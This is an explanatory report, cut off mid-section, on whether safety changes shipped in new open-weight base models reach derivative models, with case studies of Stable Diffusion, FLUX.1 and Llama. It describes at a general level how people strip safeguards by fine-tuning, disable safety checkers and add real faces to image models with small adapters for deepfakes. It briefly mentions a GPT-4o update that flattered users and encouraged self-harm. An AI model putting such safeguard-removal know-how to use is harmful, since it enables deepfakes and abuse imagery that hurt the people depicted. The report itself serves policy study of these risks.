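# Spreading safety changes to derivative AI models through new base-model releases

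## How a change to a base model reaches the models built on it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learns in training and uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight. Other people alter these models for their own purposes and publish the results, which others then alter in turn. Whoever releases the version that others build on is *upstream*, and whoever builds on it is *downstream*.

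Upstream developers sometimes want to correct a model they have already released. A *safety change* is any change they make to reduce harm, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or fixing a security hole. They can publish the corrected version, but nobody has to adopt it. Developers can try to encourage adoption by *bundling*, which means shipping the safety change in a release that also improves the model in ways people want for other reasons. They hope that people who adopt the release for better coding or sharper images will get the safety change too.

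### Base models and derivatives

A *base model* is a model that others are built from. It may be a *pretrained model*, which has had only its initial training on a large body of data, or an *instruction-tuned model*, which its developer has trained further to follow requests. A *derivative* is a model made from another model's weights. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped the models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. On 30 June 2025 it counted 28,384 base models and four kinds of derivative: 115,211 fine-tuned models, 98,143 quantized copies, 79,254 adapters and 13,028 merges.

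Fine-tuning a model means continuing to train it on new examples, such as samples of legal drafting. This changes the weights, and the developer publishes a complete new set. A quantized copy is the same model with each weight stored less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller machine. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay unchanged. In the common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the file holds two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W that it modifies, and the adapted model computes with W + BA instead of W. Training fits BA to one particular W, so the adapter may no longer work as intended when a new release changes W. If the new matrix has a different shape, BA cannot be added to it at all. An adapter therefore normally works only with its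 own base model or close relatives.

Derivative models are stored as files, and a copy on someone else's disk does not update automatically when the original changes. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a field in which developers can name a derivative's base model, and the site uses it to display family relations. Hugging Face also suggests publishing quantized versions in separate repositories, linked to the original by the same field. The field records the relationship but does not transfer updated weights. Often even this record is missing. Rahman and colleagues found that only 50,156 of some 1.8 million models, or 2.79%, provided a family tree, while about 550,000 had no metadata beyond their names.

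People reach closed models only through the developer's own service. The host can therefore roll out a fix to everyone, whereas an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that anyone adopts it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere keep working. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024)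 notes that the original developer also cannot retire systems that others have built on the weights.

### Stay, rebase or backport

When a new version appears, a downstream developer has three options.

When a new base model is released, the easiest choice for developers who built on the old one is to keep using it. The old weights work exactly as before, which for some users is their main attraction. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers have reason to stay with a known version of an open-weight model because it is fixed, while a new version can behave in unexpected ways, even if its developer only added more pretraining data from similar sources. A company that has spent months testing a product has much the same reason not to change the model it uses.

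To *rebase* is to move the product onto the newer version, with all its changes. The work involved depends on the type of derivative. Someone who publishes quantized copies reruns the conversion. Someone with a fine-tuned model or an adapter has to train again on the new weights, which requires still having the training data, and then check that the result is as good as the old one. A merge is harder still, because its maker may need new versions of all the parent models.

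The remaining option is to *backport*, that is, to carry only one change from the newer version to the older one. Software maintainers do this routinely, because a security fix may be a few lines of code. Whether it works with model weights depends on the change. A developer can approximate new refusal training by training the old model on similar examples. Filtering of pretraining data is harder to backport, because the old model has already learned from the material that was later removed, and knowledge is hard to take out of a model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build fully open search agents, explains that an organisation can go on training a checkpoint (a saved set of weights), but rebuilding the model from a different mixture of data takes materials and recipes that the original developer may never have released. In practice, rebasing is the only way to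 get this kind of change.

### The proposal and its conditions

The idea of displacing a bad model with a better one appears in print mostly in passing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, comes closest to stating it in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. In two sentences under the heading of pulling and replacing systems, the institute says that stopping downloads can slow a harmful model's spread and that developers can also "accelerate the obsolescence of a harmful system" by offering a safer version in its place. Casper and colleagues list pulling and replacing models among the nontechnical measures that their paper does not cover.

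The proposal works only if downstream developers adopt the new release and the safety change survives whatever training they do on it, a property called *durability*. The old version also has to fall out of use, because while it circulates, anyone who wants the removed behaviour can still get it there.

How much that last condition matters depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives careless medical advice, moving 80% of its users to a better model removes about 80% of the harm. But one remaining copy of the old model may be enough for someone who wants help building a weapon, even if most other users have switched.

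Adoption comes down to a choice that each downstream developer makes separately. Let G be the value to that developer of the new release's extra capability, C the cost of moving, and L the value of whatever the safety change takes away. The developer moves if

G > C + L

Bundling a safety change with new capabilities raises G, what a developer gains from the new release's capabilities. A safety change shipped alone has a G of roughly zero, so it attracts only developers who want the change itself, for whom L, the loss from the change, is negative. For example, a company that sells a homework helper may be glad to lose the explicit content. Adding capabilities also attracts developers who are indifferent to the safety change and would not otherwise have adopted it.

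L varies between developers, and those who most want the behaviour that a safety change removes have the most reason to keep the old model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) compares safety updates with ordinary software patches. A patch fixes a flaw that could hurt the user, so the user gains by installing it, though many users fail to, often because they do not know that their version is out of date. A safety update to a model often removes something the model used to do. People who want that function (the paper's example is nude art from an image generator) have a reason to keep the old version and sometimes a reason to keep quiet about its flaws. Even if nine in ten developers adopted a new release, most of the use that prompted the safety change could therefore continue on the old one.

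There is also a way round the choice. A developer can move to the new release and then train the safety change out of it. If R is the cost of doing that, the developer never has to bear a loss larger than R, and the condition becomes

G > C + min(L, R)

Safeguards are evidently easy to remove in many cases, since Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable them. The developers who matter most here can move to a new base model and strip out a fragile safety change, but if the change is harder to remove, more of them will stay on their current model. Adoption figures alone therefore cannot show whether a release made its derivatives safer or its safety change was just easy to remove.

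G also depends on which other models are available. If a rival publishes an equally capable model without the safety change, upstream's own release has less of an advantage, and developers may replace the old version with the rival's model instead.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Suppose a base model has 1,000 derivatives in use (the *stock*) when a new release adds a safety change. Over the next year, developers rebuild 10% of the stock on the new release. They also make 500 new derivatives (the *flow*), 60% of them from the new release. The change survives further training in 70% of the models built on the new release.

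| Derivatives | Number | On the new release | Safety change still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (stock) | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| New (flow) | 500 | 300 | 210 |
| Total | 1,500 | 400 | 280 |

The safety change works in 280 of 1,500 derivatives, or 18.7%, even though most new projects chose the release that contained it. Most of the derivatives where it doesn't work are the 900 old ones that nobody rebuilt. Even if every new project had started from the new release and the change had never failed, it would have worked in only 600 derivatives, or 40%.

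The share of derivatives in which the change works rises over time, up to a limit. Suppose that each later year adds another 500 derivatives with the same 60% and 70% rates, and that nobody rebuilds or retires any more. The share reaches 30.3% after four years and keeps rising towards its limit of 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Retiring old derivatives raises the share further and sooner. If the 900 old derivatives had dropped out of use during the first year, the change would have worked in 280 of the remaining 600, or 46.7%. The share therefore depends heavily on the *adoption lag*, the time between an upstream release and its use in a given downstream product or model.

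Counting models may be the wrong measure, though, because it gives an abandoned student project the same weight as a chatbot with a million users. If developers keep their busiest products current and neglect the rest, the 400 derivatives on the new release might handle 80% of all requests. If the change survives for 70% of those requests, it works in 56% of use. If instead one hugely popular derivative stays on the old version and the 400 handle only 10% of requests, the figure drops to 7%, even though the change still survives in the same 280 models. Weighting by harm could give a different and probably worse figure, since the selection problem implies that the requests the change targets will be concentrated in the 1,100 derivatives still on the old version.

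Nobody can do this weighting properly for a real model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe how they use, adapt or pass them on. Download counts are the usual substitute, but they record how often people fetched a file, which can differ greatly from how often they ran it.

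### What the family trees look like

The example puts every derivative one step away from the base model, but real families can be deeper. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the parent links that developers had logged in a snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many of the family trees are broad and shallow, with one popular model and many direct descendants, but some run to nearly 40 generations.

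One of their cases is a language model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series, with 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned models. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, so the other 128 derivatives all descend from IBM's model through one of those two. If the developers of those two models do not rebuild them on a new Granite release, a safety change in that release reaches the 128 only where a developer further down rebuilds from a different parent model. The share of models that receive the change can also shrink quickly with each generation. If half the developers at each level rebuild, and each waits for the level above, the change reaches one in eight models in the third generation.

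Laufer and colleagues also measured what passes from parent to child. Across 320,065 parent-child links, the child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98%, mostly moving from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model carries a different licence, it is most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, this drift often violates the upstream terms. Model cards, which describe a model and its risks, are on average about half as long for children as for parents, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

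Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were also more alike, on average, than either was to the parent. Random modifications would produce the opposite result, so downstream developers seem to be modifying their models in similar ways. If one of these shared modifications counteracted a safety change, it would weaken that change in many models across the family rather than in a scattered few.

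That last step is speculative, because the study compared metadata and model cards and did not test how any model behaves. It also covered only the links that developers had logged. A licence or a warning reaches a derivative only if somebody copies it across, and judging by the figures, people often don't. Any model built on the new release inherits a change in the weights, and weakening that change takes further training. If an upstream developer uses a notice in the model card to warn of a flaw in the old version, many of the derivatives' cards will probably omit it.

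## Stable Diffusion: which releases replaced the old one, and which did not

In November 2022 the London company Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight model for generating images from text descriptions. The company had tried to make the weights themselves safer by filtering most sexual images out of the training data. Version 2.0 also offered larger images and several new tools, but many people who made derivatives refused to switch. They preferred version 1.5, which was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face almost two years later. Yet SDXL, a 2023 release that Stability AI apparently filtered as well, did win a large following, so filtering alone is a poor explanation for the failure of 2.0.

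### Versions 1.4 and 1.5

Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A component called the text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide each step. The first public release, version 1.4 of August 2022, used OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, an index of about five billion captioned images on the web, some of them pornographic.

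The protection against explicit output was mostly outside the weights. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, added a safety checker to the image-generation script, but people can use the weights without that script. Esser also advised against using the weights in products without further safeguards. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, a study of shared image models, point out that users can easily disable such filters once they have downloaded the model.

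Version 1.5 followed in October 2022, with the same design and text encoder but longer training. Runway, a New York company whose researchers had helped create the first version, published it, while Stability AI paid for the computing. The two companies disagreed about the release. *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, records a takedown request against Runway's page, and then a message from Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, that the request had been "reversed". Stability AI later stressed that it had neither released nor maintained 1.5, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Stability AI soon wanted people to stop using 1.5, but it did not control the page they were downloading it from.

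### Version 2.0 and its filter

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* lists the new model's benefits to users. The model could generate images at 768 by 768 pixels as well as at 512 by 512. It came with an upscaler that enlarges images fourfold and a tool that estimates the depth of a scene and redraws the scene with the same layout. Stability AI also replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an encoder whose training data is public, and said this made the images much better. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, agreed that the images were noticeably better.

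Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on a filtered part of LAION-5B. LAION's classifier estimates the probability that each image is pornographic. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1, so even an image with an estimated probability of 15% was excluded. A cut-off that low removes nearly all the pornographic images, but it also removes many harmless ones, most likely pictures of people.

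Mostaque said the filter was meant to prevent images of child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual.) A model trained on images of children and on pornography can combine the two, even if none of its training images show abuse. Stability AI therefore filtered out the sexual images and kept the images of children.

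Users of Stable Diffusion 2 were furious, and about more than nudity. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reported that "a step back" and "a regression" were among the milder comments on the main Stable Diffusion forum. The model no longer produced recognisable celebrities or pictures "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy artist whose name users had been adding to all kinds of prompts. The newsletter predicted that apps built on Stable Diffusion would not switch to the new version, though they would normally adopt a technically better one. Unstable Diffusion, a group that made sexual images, planned to raise money for its own unrestricted models.

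Mostaque answered that critics could put back whatever they missed. He argued that removing something from a trained model is hard and adding to it is easy, so Stability AI would supply a clean "pizza base" and the community would choose the toppings. This makes sense as a pitch for bundling, because derivative makers lose little if they can easily restore what was removed. But it conflicts with his reason for the filter. Anyone who fine-tunes 2.0 on adult pornography gets a model trained on both children and sexual content, the combination he wanted to prevent. The filter could protect people who ran 2.0 unmodified and make abuse images more laborious to produce, but it could do little for a derivative whose maker had added sexual content back.

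Stability AI loosened the filter within two weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The filter had improved images of architecture, interiors and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Stability AI made 2.1 by training the 2.0 weights further. According to the checkpoint list on Hugging Face, it trained the 768-pixel model for 55,000 more steps at the old cut-off of 0.1, then 155,000 at 0.98, where the filter drops only images that the classifier is almost certain about.

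### Was it the filter or the encoder?

Version 2.0 changed both the training data and the text encoder, so comparing it with 1.5 cannot show which change caused the problems. The complaints give a slight indication, because they were about different things.

The loss of artists and celebrities seems to be due to the new encoder. Mostaque wrote, "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," and denied that his company had removed artists from the data. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, also attributed the end of the Rutkowski trick to the new encoder, and noted that another technique, telling the model what to leave out of the picture, now worked extremely well. The Algorithmic Bridge instead says that Stability AI deleted famous artists' names from the captions but kept their work. Neither explanation involves the pornography filter.

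For pictures of people, comparing versions 2.0 and 2.1 is closer to an experiment. Both use the same OpenCLIP encoder, according to the model card in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, but 2.1 had a looser filter for part of its training. Stability AI reported that 2.1 produced better anatomy and hands, which the unchanged encoder cannot explain. The 210,000 extra training steps might explain it, and a proper test would have trained a second copy for equally long with the old filter cut-off. But the company's own explanation, that the strict filter had removed too many pictures of people, fits the result well. Many old prompts also began to work again in 2.1, which suggests that missing pictures caused part of the problem users had blamed on the encoder.

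How little it took is interesting too. Adding up the steps in the model cards, the 768-pixel version of 2.1 trained for about 1.9 million steps, and only the last 155,000 of them, or 8%, used the looser cut-off. If that was enough to restore much of what the filter had removed, then Mostaque was right that content is easy to put back. (He had more equipment than most of his critics, of course. The model card lists 256 high-end GPUs.)

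This evidence does not establish why people stayed on 1.5. Separating the filter's effect from the encoder's would require a release with the strict filter and the old encoder, or one with the new encoder and no filter, and Stability AI made neither. We know only that loosening the filter in 2.1 did not bring the derivative makers back. Version 2.1 still lacked most sexual content, required new prompts, and had the reputation of 2.0.

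### SDXL and Stability AI's later releases

SDXL, released in July 2023, was a much bigger upgrade. It generated images at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and its image network was about three times as large. It also used two text encoders, which brought back OpenAI's CLIP alongside a larger OpenCLIP.

SDXL may have had a filter problem of its own. Justin Maier founded Civitai, the main site for sharing derivatives of image models. In December 2023, he said that SDXL had become worse at human bodies because Stability AI had filtered adult content from the training data, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. His site has an obvious interest in the matter, and he could not observe whether filtering was the cause. He still expected hobbyists to change and improve the model regardless of the base model's limits.

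SDXL became a second standard base model but did not replace Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) names them as the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face around January 2025, eighteen months after SDXL's release. Together they had 5 million downloads a month, of which 1.5 accounted for over 3 million and SDXL for under 2 million.

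Users rejected Stable Diffusion 3 as they had 2.0, but faster. Stability AI released it on 12 June 2024, and within hours users were posting generated images of women with upside-down bodies and mangled hands. Many blamed filtering of the training data. Stability AI reported in its research paper on the model that it had removed explicit images before training, but 404 Media could not establish that this caused the errors, and Stability AI did not answer its questions. Some users got better bodies by listing sexual terms among the things the model should avoid. This suggests that the model had learned something about those terms, but it is little evidence of how well the model had learned anatomy.

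Derivative makers knew how to repair bad anatomy, but the licence kept them from trying. On 17 June Civitai temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 and every model trained on its output. Maier feared that the terms gave Stability AI power over fine-tuned models, and even over any model with Stable Diffusion 3 images in its training data. Stability AI was in financial trouble, and he feared that a future owner of the rights could demand fees or removals a year later. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, objected that people would not own the models they fine-tuned. Within two weeks of the release, Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular interface for running Stable Diffusion, had announced a joint effort to develop openly licensed models without Stability AI.

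Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024. The company's licence page, as ConductAtlas tracked it in 2026, offers 3.5 for free but refers businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to an enterprise licence. A few months after 3.5 came out, 1.5 and SDXL were still the most downloaded versions, ahead of both 3 and 3.5.

### FLUX.1, and what people made with it

By then the strongest competition came from a new company, Black Forest Labs, which released FLUX.1 in August 2024. FLUX.1 produced better images than earlier open models and worked well with adapters. Less than six months after release, its most popular version, FLUX.1-dev, had 1.1 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, about a third as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

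Hawkins and colleagues set out to count the derivatives built to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of identifiable people. They began with Civitai, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, and 80% of them were LoRA adapters. Together, the tagged models had been downloaded almost 15 million times.

To compare base models, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They discarded plain copies, quantized versions and models with very few downloads, and on Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. That left 15,349 derivatives. They labelled each one by hand, using its name and description to judge whether its maker meant it to depict a real person. For ethical reasons, they generated no images.

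| Derivatives made for deepfakes | Stable Diffusion | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) |
| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11.2%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35.3%) |
| Both sites | 810 of 10,991 (7.4%) | 1,271 of 4,358 (29.2%) |

About 96% of these models targeted women. On Civitai, FLUX.1 deepfake adapters gathered 721,705 downloads in under five months, nearly as many as the 759,049 that Stable Diffusion deepfake adapters gathered in two years. Uploads of "Celebrity" models of all kinds also jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out.

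In the same table, FLUX.1 accounts for 3,072 of the 10,191 Civitai adapters sampled, or 30%, and all versions of Stable Diffusion together account for the other 70%. The true shares could be quite different, because a search by name misses any adapter whose maker did not mention the base model.

This comparison doesn't establish that FLUX.1 is four times as prone to misuse, because the models come from different periods. The Stable Diffusion models date back to 2022, while the FLUX.1 models all come from the last months of 2024, when adapters had become easy to make and deepfake uploaders had found a market. Comparing FLUX.1 adapters with SDXL adapters from the same months would be fairer. Still, the direction of the difference is hard to dispute, and it complicates the selection problem described earlier, because it shows that people who want a harmful function don't always stay with the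 old model. These users moved to a new release quickly because it made better pictures and they could easily add a missing face. Tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues cite say this takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of training. When adding a face is this easy, a base model that has never seen a given celebrity offers that person almost no protection.

### Why some releases spread

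Makers of derivative models could have adopted or rejected each release for several reasons. The releases differ in enough ways that comparing them rules out some of these reasons.

| Release | Sexual images filtered out | Licence | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | Close to that of 1.5 | Low |
| SDXL | Yes, according to Maier | Same as 2.0 | High, alongside 1.5 |
| 3 | Yes | New and restrictive | Low, with a ban on Civitai |
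| FLUX.1-dev | Unclear | Non-commercial | High |

Hardware may well explain why 1.5 stayed in use after larger models came out. Version 1.5 takes up about 5 gigabytes, and many people own a graphics card that can run it but would struggle with SDXL. Training an adapter for FLUX.1 takes about 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which only the most expensive consumer cards have. Hardware does not explain the failure of 2.0, which Stability AI built to run on a single GPU, like the version before it.

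The licence doesn't explain why 2.0 failed to replace the old release either, because its terms were almost the same as before and, if anything, less restrictive. The licence clearly mattered for Stable Diffusion 3. Its terms were worse than before, and Civitai gave them as the reason for its ban. But the model was also worse at drawing human bodies. FLUX.1-dev then spread under a non-commercial licence, so people seem willing to accept restrictive terms for a model that is good enough.

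Existing adapters were a real obstacle to Stable Diffusion 2.0 replacing 1.5. The image network takes in the prompt through matrices whose size must match the text encoder's output. For each piece of the prompt, CLIP produced 768 numbers in 1.5 and OpenCLIP produced 1,024 in 2.0. Adapters for image models modify these matrices among others, as Yuan and colleagues describe, so an adapter made for 1.5 does not fit 2.0.

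However, existing derivatives do not explain why people chose 1.5 over 2.0, because there were few to lose in November 2022. Stability AI spoke of "hundreds" of models and other projects built on the first version, and Civitai opened only that month. Most derivatives came later, and one count that Hawkins and colleagues cite put the number of fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models on Civitai alone above 100,000. People chose 1.5 while switching was still easy, and the models they then built on it made switching harder. If Stability AI had saved the strict filter for a release as good as SDXL, many of those models might have been built on a filtered base. This is speculation, but it suggests that a failed release can hurt the adoption of later releases too.

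The existing stock of adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was an obstacle for every later release. SDXL could not use those adapters either, but it still attracted a huge number of new ones. New work went partly to SDXL, while existing work stayed on 1.5, which continued to have users.

That leaves quality and filtering, which are hard to separate. The releases that spread were better at what makers of derivative models cared about, which for most of them was pictures of people. Version 2.0 was better at buildings but worse at people, largely because of the filter. The filter therefore removed a function that some users wanted and also reduced the capability gain that was supposed to get users to switch. In the earlier condition, a clumsy filter raises L, the value of what users lose, and lowers G, the value of what they gain. SDXL suggests that a filtered model can succeed when G is large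 enough to absorb both effects.

This reading is based on a few releases, each of which changed several things at once, and on what people said in forums and interviews. It also describes the average maker of derivative models. For people who wanted sexual images, filtering probably was the main reason to stay with version 1.5. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images, and attributed this to dissatisfaction with the later, more filtered versions.

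### The clause about using the latest version

For a short time, Stability AI and its partners had also had a way to move people to new versions, at least on paper. Clause 7 of the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence of 22 August 2022 that Esser published with version 1.4, required users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." It also reserved the licensor's right to update the model "through electronic means" and to modify its output through updates.

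Version 2.0 was the release that Stability AI most wanted people to adopt, but its revised licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated 24 November, dropped the duty to use the latest version. It also dropped the right to update the model remotely. Clause 7 is a single sentence reserving the right to restrict use that violates the licence. Most of the other terms, including the list of forbidden uses, are almost word for word the same as before.

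The sentence in clause 7 of the first Stable Diffusion licence was probably boilerplate. Four days earlier, BigScience (2022), a research collaboration that built an open language model, had published a general-purpose licence with an identical clause 7, and Esser acknowledged that he based his own on BigScience's work. The clause makes more sense for software that checks for updates than for a downloaded file of weights.

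It is doubtful that clause 7 of the licence, which asked users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of the Model, could have been used to move people from 1.5 to 2.0. The licence defines "the Model" as the trained assemblies that accompany it, and 2.0 was a separate model, trained from scratch and issued under different terms. A user could reasonably argue that 1.5 was the latest version of the old model. "Reasonable efforts" is also a soft standard for someone whose product would stop working properly after the switch. The duty applied only weakly to derivatives, too. Clause 4 requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the licence and make the use restrictions enforceable, but it does not specifically require the same enforceability for clause 7. Because licence terms often change or disappear between parent and child models, few downstream users probably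 knew about the duty.

### What the withdrawal of 1.5 changed

The last attempt to get rid of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was to take it down. It began with Thiel's Stanford report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The report checked LAION-5B against databases of known abuse images, used classifiers to look for others, and found many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION took the dataset offline at once. In August 2024 it published a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, and Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the original.

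At the end of August, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not taken the model down. Version 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads from the site in the month before its removal.

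Software that fetched the model from Runway's address could no longer find it. On the page of a related tool, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a notice, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, advising people to use another copy. Many other copies remained available. Civitai still offered 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only on evidence of misuse. On Hugging Face itself, the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a mirror of Runway's page by people unaffiliated with Runway. Another copy, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, points to a file that is bit-for-bit identical to the original. Its maintainers describe the model as several generations out of date and say that they preserve it for purposes such as testing.

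Around the turn of the year, Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Runway's page had been gone for months, so these must have come from re-uploaded copies. Downloads had fallen by up to half since August. The withdrawal may have contributed, but the figures can't separate its effect from the release of FLUX.1 that same month or from the loss of automatic downloads, which make up a lot of the count and some of which would have failed when the original address stopped working.

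There is no sign that the withdrawal affected the harm that had prompted it. In November 2024, a Partnership on AI (2024) case study with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn reported that models based on 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating child sexual abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to them. The study gives the same reason Mostaque had given two years before, that the model had learned from explicit images of adults alongside innocent images of children, and also cites the abuse images in the training data. Offenders already had their copies, and many were using derivatives that had never depended on Runway's page.

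Ordinary interest in Stable Diffusion 1.5 faded slowly. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 261 new adapters for it on the sharing site LibLib in one month between July and August 2025, almost three years after its release.

A company can easily retire a model that it runs for its customers. The hosting service DeepInfra says on its *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* page that it has replaced 1.5 with SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, because too few people were using 1.5. Requests for 1.5 still work, but SDXL Turbo now handles them.

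## Llama: what Meta changed between releases, and who kept building on them

Meta released four generations of its Llama language models between early 2023 and April 2025. In the second half of 2024, developers built more new models on Llama than on any other family. Each generation was more capable than the last, and from Llama 2 onwards each came with new safety work, so the series looks like a long trial of bundling. But Meta did most of that safety work in parts of the release that developers could leave out, whereas Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, so everyone who used that model got the effects of the filter.

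### What was in each release

From Llama 2 on, Meta published most models in two versions, pretrained and instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned version, labelled "Chat" in Llama 2 and "Instruct" from Llama 3 on, is also trained to refuse dangerous requests. Meta also publishes Llama Guard, a separate language model that flags harmful content in a user's prompt or the main model's answer. Application developers decide whether to run it.

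Meta released Llama 1 in early 2023 as pretrained weights only, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (individual weights). Llama 2 followed in July 2023, trained on 40% more text and with double the context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9, up from 63.4 for the largest Llama 1 model.

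Meta chose not to filter toxic text out of Llama 2's pretraining data. Touvron, Martin and colleagues explain in *Llama 2* (2023) that unfiltered data makes the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. They also observed that models pretrained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later. They warned developers to deploy the pretrained model only after "significant safety tuning".

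Meta did that tuning itself for Llama 2-Chat. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful text about social groups, 24.6% of the largest pretrained Llama 2 model's outputs were toxic, slightly more than the 21.8% for the largest Llama 1. For the Chat version of the same size, the figure was 0.01%. Someone who moved from the largest Llama 1 to the largest Llama 2 therefore got a much less toxic model or a slightly more toxic one, depending on whether they downloaded the Chat or the pretrained version.

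Meta changed more in Llama 3, released in April 2024. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) describes a training set seven times as large as Llama 2's, with four times as much code. This time Meta did filter the pretraining data for sexual content. Llama 3.1 followed in July with a 405-billion-parameter model, the ability to use tools such as a search engine, and a context length of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), up from about 8,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) lists pretraining filters against adult sites and sites that Meta ranked as harmful. But Meta did the safety training after pretraining, in the stage that produces the instruction-tuned weights.

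Later in 2024, Llama 3.2 added small models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, as well as larger ones that accept images, and Llama 3.3 added a new 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 4 came out in April 2025. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta trained it on text, images and video together, using more than twice as much data as it had for Llama 3. Meta again combined filtered pretraining data, safety training and separate filters.

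| Release | Main gains | Safety work in the pretrained weights | Safety work in the instruction-tuned weights | Separate filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | More data, longer context | No filtering of toxic text | Refusal training | Llama Guard, later in 2023 |
| Llama 3 | Much more data, better coding and reasoning | Filtering of sexual content | Refusal training with fewer false refusals | Llama Guard 2, Code Shield |
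| Llama 3.1 | 405B model, long context, tool use | Filtering of adult and harmful sites | Refusal training for more languages and long documents | Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard |
| Llama 4 | Image input, context of up to 10 million tokens | Data filtering | Safety training, fewer refusals on political topics | Llama Guard 4 |

### What a developer can leave out

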